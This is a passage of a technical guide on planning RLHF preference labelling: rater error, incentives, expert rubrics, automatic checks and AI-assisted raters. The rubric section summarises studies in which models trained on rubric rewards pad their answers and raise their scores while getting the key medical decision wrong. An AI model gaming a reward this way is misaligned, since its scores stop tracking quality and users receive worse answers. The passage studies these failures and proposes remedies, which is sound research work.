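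Suppose raters have a preference on 80% of pairs and are right on 80% of those, but guess at random on the rest. If they must always choose, 74% of their labels will be right. By the earlier formula, 100 such labels carry about as much information as 23 error-free ones. If raters can answer "no preference" and the planner discards those pairs, the remaining 80 labels carry more information, equal to about 29 error-free ones.

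A rater may have no preference because two outputs are equally good or because they can't tell which is better, and a single "no preference" button doesn't record which reason applies. If the outputs are equally good, the reward model should give them equal scores. If one is better but the rater can't tell which, equal scores are wrong, and the pair should go to someone who can judge it. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that contractors couldn't compare, but kept those that contractors called equally good and used them to push the predicted probability of preferring either output towards 50%.

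Forcing a choice does more damage when raters don't pick at random. On the painkiller question, the labels may show a clear preference for A even if most raters would have pressed "cannot judge" given the option.

Some raters who should use the button won't. Zhou and colleagues let participants say they were unsure, but people still accepted many wrong answers to hard questions. Abstention works for raters who know they lack a fact, but a rater who wrongly believes that over-the-counter drugs are always safe will choose A without hesitation.

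Pay also affects when raters skip a comparison. They have a reason to guess if skipping earns nothing, and a reason to skip difficult work if it earns as much as judging. One solution is to pay for skips but mix in some pairs that every qualified rater should be able to judge, so that raters who skip those are easy to identify. The planner should also send skipped pairs to experts, because deleting them would leave the reward model with the fewest labels on the questions that ordinary raters find hardest.

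### Time limits and tired raters

The right time limit depends on the task. Raters can compare short video clips in seconds, but CH-Wang and colleagues' raters needed about seven minutes per pair. Wen and colleagues' three-minute limit would have stopped most of them from finishing properly. A minimum time is less risky, but it removes only the raters who most obviously rushed. In the DxHF study, Shi and colleagues excluded people who spent less than ten seconds per response, and the remaining raters still agreed with the gold label only 61.6% of the time in the plain view.

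A planner can test whether raters need more time by giving comparable raters the same gold pairs under two limits, say three minutes and ten. If accuracy rises with the longer limit, the raters were short of time. If it stays the same, they probably lack the knowledge or tools to check the answers, and extra minutes would only add cost.

Fatigue is harder to plan for because it could cause independent errors, such as random slips, or a shared error, if tired raters start to favour the same kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss shared errors in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026). They suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation, especially on prompts about distress or loneliness.

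The paper offers a hypothesis and a way to test it, but no measurements from preference raters. Most of the evidence it cites of psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers repeatedly view violent or abusive material. Its numerical example shows how the bias could remain however many labels the developer averages. If raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, they choose it three percentage points more often overall (0.20 × 0.15). A pair that would otherwise split 50–50 then splits 53–47 in favour of the comforting answer.

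Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that testing whether preferences change with exposure to distressing material requires records of individual raters, which companies rarely publish. A planner who runs a labelling project has those records, and can place comparable gold pairs near the start and end of each session to see whether accuracy falls and whether the late errors favour one kind of answer. The planner should vary which pairs come late, so that errors caused by harder pairs aren't mistaken for fatigue.

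### What the planner can see of a rater's effort

A company that wants careful labels can't observe how much effort raters make, so it has to pay them for something it can measure. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how many labels a company would have to check to tell careful raters from careless ones.

In their model, a rater treats a share η of items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Even careful people can prefer different outputs, so an expert who labels the same items will sometimes disagree with a fully careful rater. The expected rate of agreement with the expert is

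agreement = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. For a single pair, c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater chooses A and q is the chance that the expert does. If both would certainly choose A, c is 1. If both would choose A only 60% of the time, c is 0.04, and even a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert just 52% of the time.

The table shows how much checking this requires if the planner wants to pass at least 80% of raters who are careful on every item, and at most 5% of those who are careful on only 80% of items.

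| How careful people divide on each pair | Agreement if careful on 80% of items | Agreement if careful on all items | Items to check per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the same output | 90% | 100% | 29 |
| 90% to 10% | 75.6% | 82% | About 260 |
| 60% to 40% | 51.6% | 52% | About 97,000 |

Real preference datasets contain many close calls. In three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, telling careful raters from careless ones took roughly 100 to 500 checks, even under favourable assumptions. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to relabel a large share of them.

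They therefore recommend repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues do. This compares each rater only with themselves, so differing tastes don't distort the result. If a careful rater changes their answer on 1% of repeats, checking 43 repeated items would meet the same standard without an expert.

In the model, careless raters choose at random, but many real ones don't. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat test with almost no effort.

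### Gold questions and bonuses

A planner can instead avoid close calls by choosing the check items in advance. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a good check item looks like the ordinary items around it and has an answer that is certain. They suggest using a few tens to about a hundred of them. To find candidates, they run an existing reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those with the largest gap in predicted preference. On most of six datasets, the most confident 10% of one such model's predictions matched the recorded label over 90% of the time.

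This method can fail badly when the reward model has learned raters' mistakes. A model trained on labels that favour reassuring answers might assign a near-certain probability to A beating B on the painkiller question. A pharmacist who correctly chose B would then fail the check and lose the bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts also review the candidates, and planners should treat that review as essential for technical subjects.

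The number of gold questions matters because raters who guess sometimes pass. With two questions and a bonus for getting both right, a rater who clicks at random wins the bonus 25% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, the same rater wins it about 5% of the time, while a rater who answers 95% of such questions correctly wins it 99% of the time.

The researchers tested their approach with 90 people on Prolific, who chose the safer of two responses in nine pairs. Two of the nine were gold questions, and people who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base pay. The gold questions stated which response to select for half the participants, but looked like the other questions for the rest.

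With ordinary-looking gold questions, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and people who failed were right on 81.1%. With openly marked ones, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from poor ones slightly better, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. But one answer out of seven changes a person's score by 14 points, and each version had only 45 participants, so the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the money made anyone more careful.

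#### A threshold or a sliding scale

The form of the bonus also affects how hard raters work, at least in theory. If the bonus is a fixed amount for reaching a pass mark, a rater has little reason to do better than pass comfortably. More gold questions make the result more predictable, so the rater can aim closer to the pass mark without much risk of missing it. If the bonus instead rises with the share of gold questions answered correctly, each additional careful answer raises the rater's expected pay.

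*How Humans Help LLMs* compares a fixed bonus with a sliding scale by how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it observed effort directly. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the fixed bonus and 1/n for the sliding scale. Going from 25 to 100 items would cut the shortfall to about 42% of its size at 25 items with the fixed bonus, and to 25% with the sliding scale. These rates don't show which rule is better when the company checks only a few items. The analysis also assumes that raters understand the pay rule and dislike uncertain income.

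#### When effort can replace knowledge

Both papers define a good rater as a committed one, whose choices match those of people in general. If most people would choose answer A to the painkiller question, a perfectly committed rater will usually choose it too. A bonus can get a rater to read both answers to the end, but reading more carefully doesn't reveal whether the warning about kidneys is true.

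Raters can make up for missing knowledge with effort if they can look things up. In this case, a few minutes with a reliable drug reference would settle the question, but the planner has to allow the search and pay for the time. If a rater earns $15 an hour and checking takes six extra minutes, the search costs them $1.50 in lost earnings, which a 50-cent bonus won't cover. Gold questions that tend to fool people also help, because a rater who can pass every one by reading alone has no reason to look anything up.

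## Using expert-written rubrics and automatic checks instead of votes

A pharmacist who labels one pair of answers to the painkiller question supplies the missing fact for that pair only. If the pharmacist writes that fact down as a criterion, such as "warns that the combination can harm the kidneys", people with no medical training can check any number of answers against it. A list of such criteria is a rubric. For some tasks, a program can check the output without anyone reading it.

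### From an expert's list to a training signal

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 finance and law professionals write rubrics for 1,100 questions drawn from their own work. Turning such a rubric into a score takes five steps:

1. An expert lists criteria for one prompt, in this case between 10 and 30. Each criterion covers a single point and is either true or false of an answer.
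2. The expert gives each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. Points without which an answer fails get 8 or more, and optional details get 1 to 3. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code that doesn't apply.
3. A second expert reviews and edits the list.
4. A grader, usually a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met.
5. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the sum of the positive weights. A negative result counts as zero.

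PRBench only tests models. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores to train models, instead of a reward model's score.

The table applies the procedure to the painkiller question, with a rubric that a pharmacist might write.

| Criterion | Weight | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can harm the kidneys | 9 | Not met | Met |
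| Says that ibuprofen can weaken the blood-pressure drug | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Names another painkiller to ask a pharmacist about | 4 | Not met | Not met |
| Is friendly and easy to follow | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Says without qualification that the combination is fine | −9 | Met | Not met |
| Total | | −7 | 15 |
| Score (total divided by 21, minimum 0) | | 0 | 0.71 |

The rater who chose A for its reassuring tone could mark all five lines correctly without knowing any pharmacology. Tone still counts, but for at most two of the 21 points.

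In *LexRubric* (2026), a collection of 12,337 legal criteria, three legal experts worked on each task's reference answer and rubric. Each expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 per task, so one task, with 19 criteria on average, cost $132 to $221. At the $18.50 per expert comparison assumed earlier, the same money would buy seven to 12 comparisons. Training can need more judgements than that on a single prompt. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, had the model write 16 answers to a prompt at a time and scored every one.

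However, a rubric written for one prompt can't score answers to another, while a reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody labelled. Rubrics for 20,000 prompts, about the number in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set, would cost $2.6 million to $4.4 million at LexRubric's rates. Gunjal and colleagues instead had language models write the rubrics from reference answers. They also tried using one generic list of criteria for every prompt, but it worked less well. A generic criterion such as "contains correct information" leaves the grader to decide what information is correct.

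### How reliably graders apply a rubric

Much of the evidence on grading comes from HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians marked criteria as met or not met. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a little under 0.4, which is modest for experts answering a yes-or-no question.

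Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement. Differences in general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and dropping the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation came from individual cases. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context the physicians needed, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Prompt writers can therefore prevent some disagreement by adding the missing facts, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that ambiguity and missing context explain only about 3% of the variation.

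Professionals agree much more on what belongs in a rubric than on whether an answer satisfies it. In PRBench, an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. When two experts graded answers to 101 tasks, their agreement (kappa) was 0.589.

Model graders do about as well as human experts. GPT-4.1's average kappa with the two PRBench experts was 0.605, and on HealthBench it agreed with physicians roughly as often as they agreed with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found slightly lower agreement between model graders and physicians (about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement) than among physicians (0.73) on 52 of the English cases.

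Much of this performance comes from the rubric. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a model judge's scores for financial work had a correlation with an expert's grades of 0.204 without a rubric and 0.627 with one. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt that asked the judge for quality scores, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. People who used the rubric reached 0.965.

Cheap graders also give credit too easily. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared graders with the majority verdict of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the majority refused it on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with 4.8% and 5.5% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. About a third of the credit wrongly given during training was for criteria with several parts, of which the answer met only one. An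 expert can avoid many of these errors by splitting a criterion such as "warns about the kidneys and suggests another painkiller" into two.

### Rubrics against other training signals

Gunjal and colleagues trained versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts using different training signals, then tested each version on 1,000 other prompts. For the rubric versions, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10. In their main experiments, this had worked better than adding up the rubric's weights.

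| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| AI grader's overall score | 23.9% |
| AI grader's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points to the plain overall score, a rubric alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model derived from reference answers. An expert might therefore save time by writing or approving one good answer, letting a model turn it into criteria, and then correcting the criteria.

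These results probably overstate the advantage of rubrics. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so a model trained on rubrics has practised for that kind of test. The best rubric method outperformed plain overall scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which don't use rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also work at Scale AI, which sells expert data. More importantly, they didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on people's preferences.

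*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. The researchers had a model write a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. They produced pairs of answers and chose the preferred answer in each pair using either checklist scores or scores from an existing reward model. They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs with DPO.

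| Method of choosing the preferred answer | IFEval (average) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Both tests measure how well a model follows specific instructions, such as rules about format. On AlpacaEval, which compares general chat answers with GPT-4's, the Skywork reward model beat the checklists by a large margin. Checklists seem to suit requests with explicit requirements, while reward models do better when overall impression matters.

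Neither study shows whether $10,000 of expert time is better spent on rubrics or on comparisons. A rubric makes sense for the painkiller question mainly because a pharmacist can state the decisive points in advance. It is much harder to write down what makes one condolence letter kinder than another, so a direct comparison may lose less of what the rater knows.

### The move of paid work towards rubrics

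Developers now pay many professionals to write rubrics. *You Could Be Next*, an article from The Verge and New York Magazine (which also appeared in Chinese in 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026), draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. It attributes the change to a worry in the industry that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. AI companies have since spent billions of dollars on professionals who write standards for work that can't be tested this way, such as financial analyses and advertisements.

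On one project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics listing in detail what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours. Other workers grade the rubrics or use them to grade chatbots. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the work to designing a bar exam. Public rubric sets remain fairly small, partly because suitable people are hard to recruit. *ProfBench* (2025), which covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, has only 80 tasks.

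Rubric writers face the same time pressure as raters. One retail specialist had to write tasks that a model would fail, and the time allowed for each fell from eight hours to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to make her prompts harder for them. Rushed work on a rubric can affect the score of every answer to that prompt, rather than just one label.

### When a program can replace the rater

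Gunjal and colleagues treat an automatic check as a rubric with a single criterion that a program marks. Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An exact-answer check compares a model's final number with the known solution. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect these programs' results, and the programs can check millions of outputs.

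A program can replace raters when success is defined precisely enough to test and passing the test is nearly the same as doing the task well. Many tasks meet only part of this standard. The checklist study used programs for items such as whether a text contains a letter at least three times, and averaged the result with an AI judge's score. No simple program can mark the kidney criterion. A search for "kidney", for example, would credit an answer that called the combination perfectly safe for the kidneys.

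Bad reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer, as Yasunaga and colleagues' experts found. Rubrics can assess what an automatic check misses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, and work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics outperformed using either alone.

Proof checkers are the strictest of these programs, but they depend on a person to state the theorem in formal language. If that statement differs slightly from what the mathematician meant, the checker will still accept a valid proof of it.

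### Errors in the checks themselves

Tests written by specialists can have a high error rate. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real software projects that human developers screened before its release. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of them and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. The 138 make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of its problems have flawed tests.

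FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with exact answers, had a similar issue. The research institute Epoch AI built it so that a program could check each solution. A June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Both sets are used to measure models, and their makers had strong reasons to get them right. Developers need far more checks for training and can't examine each one as closely, so training checks may well have a higher error rate.

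A faulty test acts like an error shared by all raters, but it affects only one problem. The harm also depends on whether the test rejects right answers, as the ones OpenAI criticised do, or accepts wrong ones. The checklist study cites evidence that rewarding bad answers often harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward good ones. But a test that rejects most correct solutions can also teach a model to guess the details that the test's author happened to expect.

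When several strong models fail a problem in the same way, the models may share a mistake or the test may be wrong. An expert who reviews these problems first will find more faulty tests per hour than one who samples at random. This review will miss tests that accept bad solutions, because those problems look easy, so the expert should also read some passing answers.

### Faults that the list does not mention

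The main objection to rubrics is that nobody can foresee every way an answer might go wrong. An answer that gives both warnings in the painkiller rubric and then recommends a dangerous dose of another drug would score at least as well as B, because no criterion covers the dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The trained model won on 85.8% of prompts when the judges used the rubrics, but the untrained version won on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

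The rubrics, which a model had written, mostly rewarded answers for including specific content. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalised faults or required the grader to verify a claim carried only 8.6%. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the share for included content was lower, but still 76.1%. Expert rubrics can also reward padding directly. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that those in one finance benchmark list many facts that the query never asked for.

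Graders may disagree on whether a rubric catches a known error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model inserted errors into answers to HealthBench questions. Three strong graders then scored the original and altered versions. All three agreed on whether the original scored higher, lower or the same for only about 38% of the pairs.

#### Easy points and critical ones

Another problem with adding up points is that an answer can make up for a missing warning with easy advice. Suppose the pharmacist adds six minor criteria worth two points each, such as taking the tablet with food and reading the label. Output C meets all six, mentions the weaker blood-pressure control, names another painkiller and is friendly, but it leaves out the warning about the kidneys. It earns 24 of 33 points, or 0.73. Output B still has 15 points and now scores only 0.45.

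*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training exploits this. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its ordinary HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria, not used in training, for whether the answer got the main decision right. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. In a test before training, deleting the key recommendation from answers lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it.

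Their remedy is to group criteria that must all hold. If the two warnings and the absence of false reassurance form one group worth 24 points, and the other criteria form a second worth 18, B earns 24 of 42 points (0.57) and C earns 18 (0.43), so B is ahead again. The researchers also gave each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. Compared with simple addition, training with grouped criteria raised the ordinary score to 35.0 and the score for the main decision to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

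Grouping criteria may also require a careful grader. The researchers had the grader give one verdict per group, but the graders that Mahmoud and colleagues studied often accepted a criterion when the answer met only part of it. It may be safer to have the grader mark each criterion separately and let a program apply the all-or-nothing rule.

Other remedies change the list or how training uses it:

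- The checklist researchers noticed that their model had started to write overviews of an answer instead of the answer. They added a heavily weighted requirement to every list, to address the request directly and without excess.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts.

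Hiding a rubric's criteria makes it harder to exploit but doesn't reveal what its author left out. To find those omissions, experts still have to make some overall comparisons. A planner can show them pairs of outputs that the rubric scores very differently, without the scores, and ask which output is better and why. If a pharmacist prefers the lower-scoring output because the other recommends a dangerous dose, the planner adds a criterion for safe dosing.

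## Giving raters AI assistance

A rubric helps only with prompts that someone has written one for. On other prompts, an AI model can help the rater by finding facts or pointing out mistakes. This can raise the rater ceiling, because the model may know things the rater doesn't, but it can also lead many raters to the same wrong choice. Planners can choose among four forms of help.

| Form of help | On the painkiller question | When it suits |
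|---|---|---|
| Retrieved evidence | The rater sees quotes from a drug reference about ibuprofen and lisinopril | A source can settle the question |
| Written critique | A note says that output A leaves out the risk to the kidneys | Flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm |
| Two opposed arguments | One model argues for A, another argues for B, and the rater decides | The debaters have evidence that the rater can't read in full |
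| Routing | The AI labels the pair if it is confident, and a person labels it if not | The AI is better overall but worse on items that a planner can identify in advance |

### Human–AI teams and their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams of a person and an AI model did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average shortfall as 0.23 standard deviations, which is small.

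A rater working with an AI can be more accurate than the rater alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the AI is right 88% of the time, the rater 75% and the two together 82%. The help improves the rater's accuracy by seven points, but the team's labels are still six points less accurate than the AI's.

The average doesn't show how many human-AI teams beat their better member, but results varied by task. MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, reports that combinations were most promising on tasks where people outperform the AI and on tasks that involve creating content. They often did badly on decision tasks, and choosing between two outputs is a decision. Current models also outperform ordinary raters on more tasks than the models in those experiments did. For both reasons, a planner should not assume that AI-assisted raters will beat the AI alone.

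### Routing items by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues looked for the part of a task that people still did better than AI. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the sentences in their gold set. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict from the rest, about 33 runs on average. The AI's confidence was the share of those runs that gave that verdict.

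Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for single crowd workers and 80.6% for their majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, still below the AI.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the workers' labels for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

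The AI labeled about 169 of the 280 sentences correctly and the workers about 200, so routing gained about 30 correct labels. It required human labels for only 15% of the sentences.

For preference data, the same method would work as follows:

1. Have an AI judge compare each pair many times, with the outputs in reverse order half the time. The share of runs that give its most common choice is its confidence.
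2. Sort a set of gold pairs into bands by confidence and calculate the AI's accuracy in each band. If the AI is right about 60% of the time at 60% confidence and 90% of the time at 90%, its confidence is well calibrated. If the numbers don't match, adjust them to the measured accuracy.
3. Have ordinary raters label the same gold pairs, and calculate their accuracy in each band.
4. Set the threshold where the raters stop being more accurate than the AI. If they aren't better in any band, sending them pairs will only add errors.
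5. Test the threshold on gold pairs that played no part in choosing it.
6. Send new pairs below the threshold to people, and repeat the comparison whenever the AI or the raters change.

Jain and colleagues skipped the fifth step. They chose the 62% threshold because it gave close to the best result on the same sentences they used to report accuracy, so the 89.3% accuracy may be slightly too high. Routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 74%, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

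A bigger weakness is that routing can't catch the AI's high-confidence mistakes. The AI kept 1,638 sentences and got about 125 wrong, well over half of the errors that remained after routing. If an AI judge picks output A as the better answer to the painkiller question with high confidence, no person will see that pair either. A planner should therefore have experts check a random sample of the pairs the AI judged with high confidence. Ordinary raters would be less useful because they are less accurate than the AI on those pairs.

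### What to show people on the hard items

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could still help people with sentences where its confidence was low. They divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 70. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual workers on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

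| What the workers saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. Quotes alone helped workers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right, but also led to over-reliance, with workers accepting the AI's judgement when it was wrong.

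Showing the AI's verdict alone did not significantly lower raters' accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong, but showing the verdict with the AI's reasoning or a confidence score did. The score should have made raters cautious, since it was never above 62% on these sentences and they could read on the screen what it meant. They also saw a warning that the AI's output could be misleading.

The likely reason is that checking takes effort, and workers can accept a verdict that comes with reasons or a number without checking it. With quotes, they still have to decide what the quotes imply. Quotes can also help when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Workers took much longer per sentence with quotes than unaided, which suggests that they read the quotes, but the experiment did not test these explanations directly.

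Routing increases the danger of copying the AI's verdict, because it sends people the items on which that verdict is least reliable. A worker who copies verdicts that are right 95% of the time will make few errors, but on the routed sentences the AI was wrong about 40% of the time.

Jain and colleagues offered other groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided workers did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

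Over-reliance also makes majority voting less useful, because the assistant gives every rater the same wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, workers who saw its reasoning and verdict were right less than half the time, so adding more workers would tend to make the majority vote less accurate on those cases.

### Practice and the gold labels

Jain and colleagues tested what the quotes could add to routing by giving them to 264 workers and taking a majority vote of their labels. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences, and overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

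However, workers from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the gain may have come from practice. A later round supports this, with single unaided workers right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Overall accuracy was about the same whether sentences were routed to unaided workers (90.3%) or to workers with quotes (90.5%). Workers who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0% on the hard sentences, significantly worse than unaided workers.

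Experienced raters have probably learned what to search for, so they can find similar quotes themselves. They also lose more than beginners do by deferring to a verdict that is often wrong. A pilot with new raters can therefore make an assistant look more useful than it will be a month later, so the planner should repeat the comparison during the project.

AI assistance may remain useful as raters gain practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that studies of human–AI teams should include learning and feedback, so that people can adapt how they use the AI. A planner could provide feedback by showing raters the correct answer after some gold items, especially those the assistant got wrong.

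The gold labels came from trained fact-checkers, who can also be wrong. If they and the crowd workers made the same mistake on a sentence and the AI got it right, the study counted the AI as wrong. Correcting one such label would lower the workers' score by one and raise the AI's by one. The workers led by about 30 on the 280 hard sentences, so correcting 15 such labels, about 5%, would eliminate their lead. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the gold labels and found them very accurate. But fact-checkers may make the most mistakes on the same sentences that confuse an AI. And as AI raters improve, when an AI disagrees with a gold label, the label will more often be the one that is wrong.

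### Written critiques

A critique points out a possible flaw, which the rater then has to confirm. This works well when confirming a flaw is much easier than finding one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Labellers listed as many flaws as they could, either alone or after seeing eight critiques written by a model.

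Labellers given AI critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took little extra time. On summaries written by a model, they found a flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unaided labellers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

Labellers might have reported more flaws only because they accepted bad critiques. To check, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The summaries' writers judged 71% of criticisms valid when labellers had seen critiques and 73% when they hadn't. The critiques helped people find real flaws without making them much less careful, but even with them people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

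The labellers in this experiment did not choose between outputs. Saunders and colleagues had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. In a comparison, a critique of one output can mislead a rater even if it is true. If a model points out that output B is long and alarming but doesn't mention that A omits the kidney risk, the rater has one more reason to choose A. A planner who uses critiques for preference data should show the same number of critiques for each output and ask for the most serious flaw first.

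#### Critiques of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in computer code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write the kind the contractors rated highly. Knowing where the bug was helped the contractors see which critiques had found it.

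The contractors who reviewed code for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Even so, the critic model found many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code where ChatGPT had introduced the bugs itself, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

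When contractors started from the critic's comments, they often deleted some but seldom added any. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but no more thorough than the critic's own. However, the teams' reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's alone. The researchers could adjust how many comments the critic wrote, with more comments meaning fewer missed bugs but more false ones. The teams balanced the two better than the critic alone did at any setting.

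For preference data, it may be worth paying a reviewer to remove false complaints, since an invented bug can make a rater reject the better program. But McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between missed and invented bugs produces the best trained model. Finding out would require collecting data and training a model separately for each balance. Their study also used short pieces of code, whereas current coding agents change many files at once.

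The team also tried the critic on other kinds of work. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless, and asked people to review the ones where the critic reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater reviewed answers that the first rater had called flawless, but without critiques, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

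This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques improved the reviewers' judgement. The critic had picked the answers in the first group because it found faults in them, while the second group wasn't selected this way. Some reviewers may also have accepted a false critique. The comparison is still good evidence that a critic can find labels worth checking again, which may be the cheapest way to use one.

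### Two opposed arguments

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 because they expected refuting a lie to be easier than defending one. In the painkiller question, a model arguing for A would have to answer an opponent that repeatedly raised concerns about the kidneys.

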